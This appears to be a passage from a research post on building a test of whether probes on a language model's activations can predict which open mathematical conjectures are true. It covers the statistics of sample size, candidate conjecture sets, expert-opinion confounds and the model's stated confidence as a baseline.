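OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that in October 2026 its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai discussed the disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*.

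Two conjectures are far too few, because a probe that guessed would get both right a quarter of the time. With 20 conjectures, half of them true, the chance of guessing at least 15 correctly is

(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 2.1%

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. The table gives similar thresholds for other sample sizes.

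| Conjectures | Correct | Chance of doing this well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 9 | 8 or more | 2.0% |
| 20 | 15 or more | 2.1% |
| 147 | 87 or more | 1.6% |

Twenty would be enough to detect only a very good probe. A probe that was right 70% of the time would get at least 15 out of 20 right in only 42% of such tests.

Nine more candidates come from the conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues counted as clear and still open. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra settled them, and Lean checked the proofs. But one argument settled two related problems and another settled three, so the nine amount to about six independent results. The local smoothing conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture, so counting both would also exaggerate the evidence.

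*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) provides a larger set of conjectures. Language models attempted 492 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, all written in Lean, and settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per attempt. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention before, which helps this test because a model is less likely to have read experts' opinions about them.

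Expert opinion is the main confound for famous conjectures. Mathematicians usually have good reasons for what they expect, so a probe could score well by following the opinions in the training data. The most informative conjectures would be those that most experts expected to be true but that turned out to be false, for the same reason that familiar falsehoods are informative in the four-cell test. The test set should also include about as many false conjectures as true ones, because otherwise a probe could score well by calling everything true.

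The model's stated confidence is a useful baseline, but the existing figures come from Khaitan and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to solve each problem, not how likely the conjecture was to be true. For the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, and it solved 10%. The estimates still ranked the solved problems above the unsolved ones with an AUROC of 0.714. With nine successes, the margin of error is about ±0.20, so the ranking may be only slightly better than chance.

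Small open-weight models would probably fail the test. Probes on models of up to 9 billion parameters already do badly on equations with two or three operations, and a model that reads a conjecture once does too little computation to search for a proof. If a probe on such a model did succeed, it would more likely be detecting expert opinion or hints in the wording than a proof the model had found internally. The test would be more interesting on a model that can settle some of these conjectures when it reasons at length. Researchers could probe that model before and after the reasoning to see whether its activations on first reading showed any sign of the answer.
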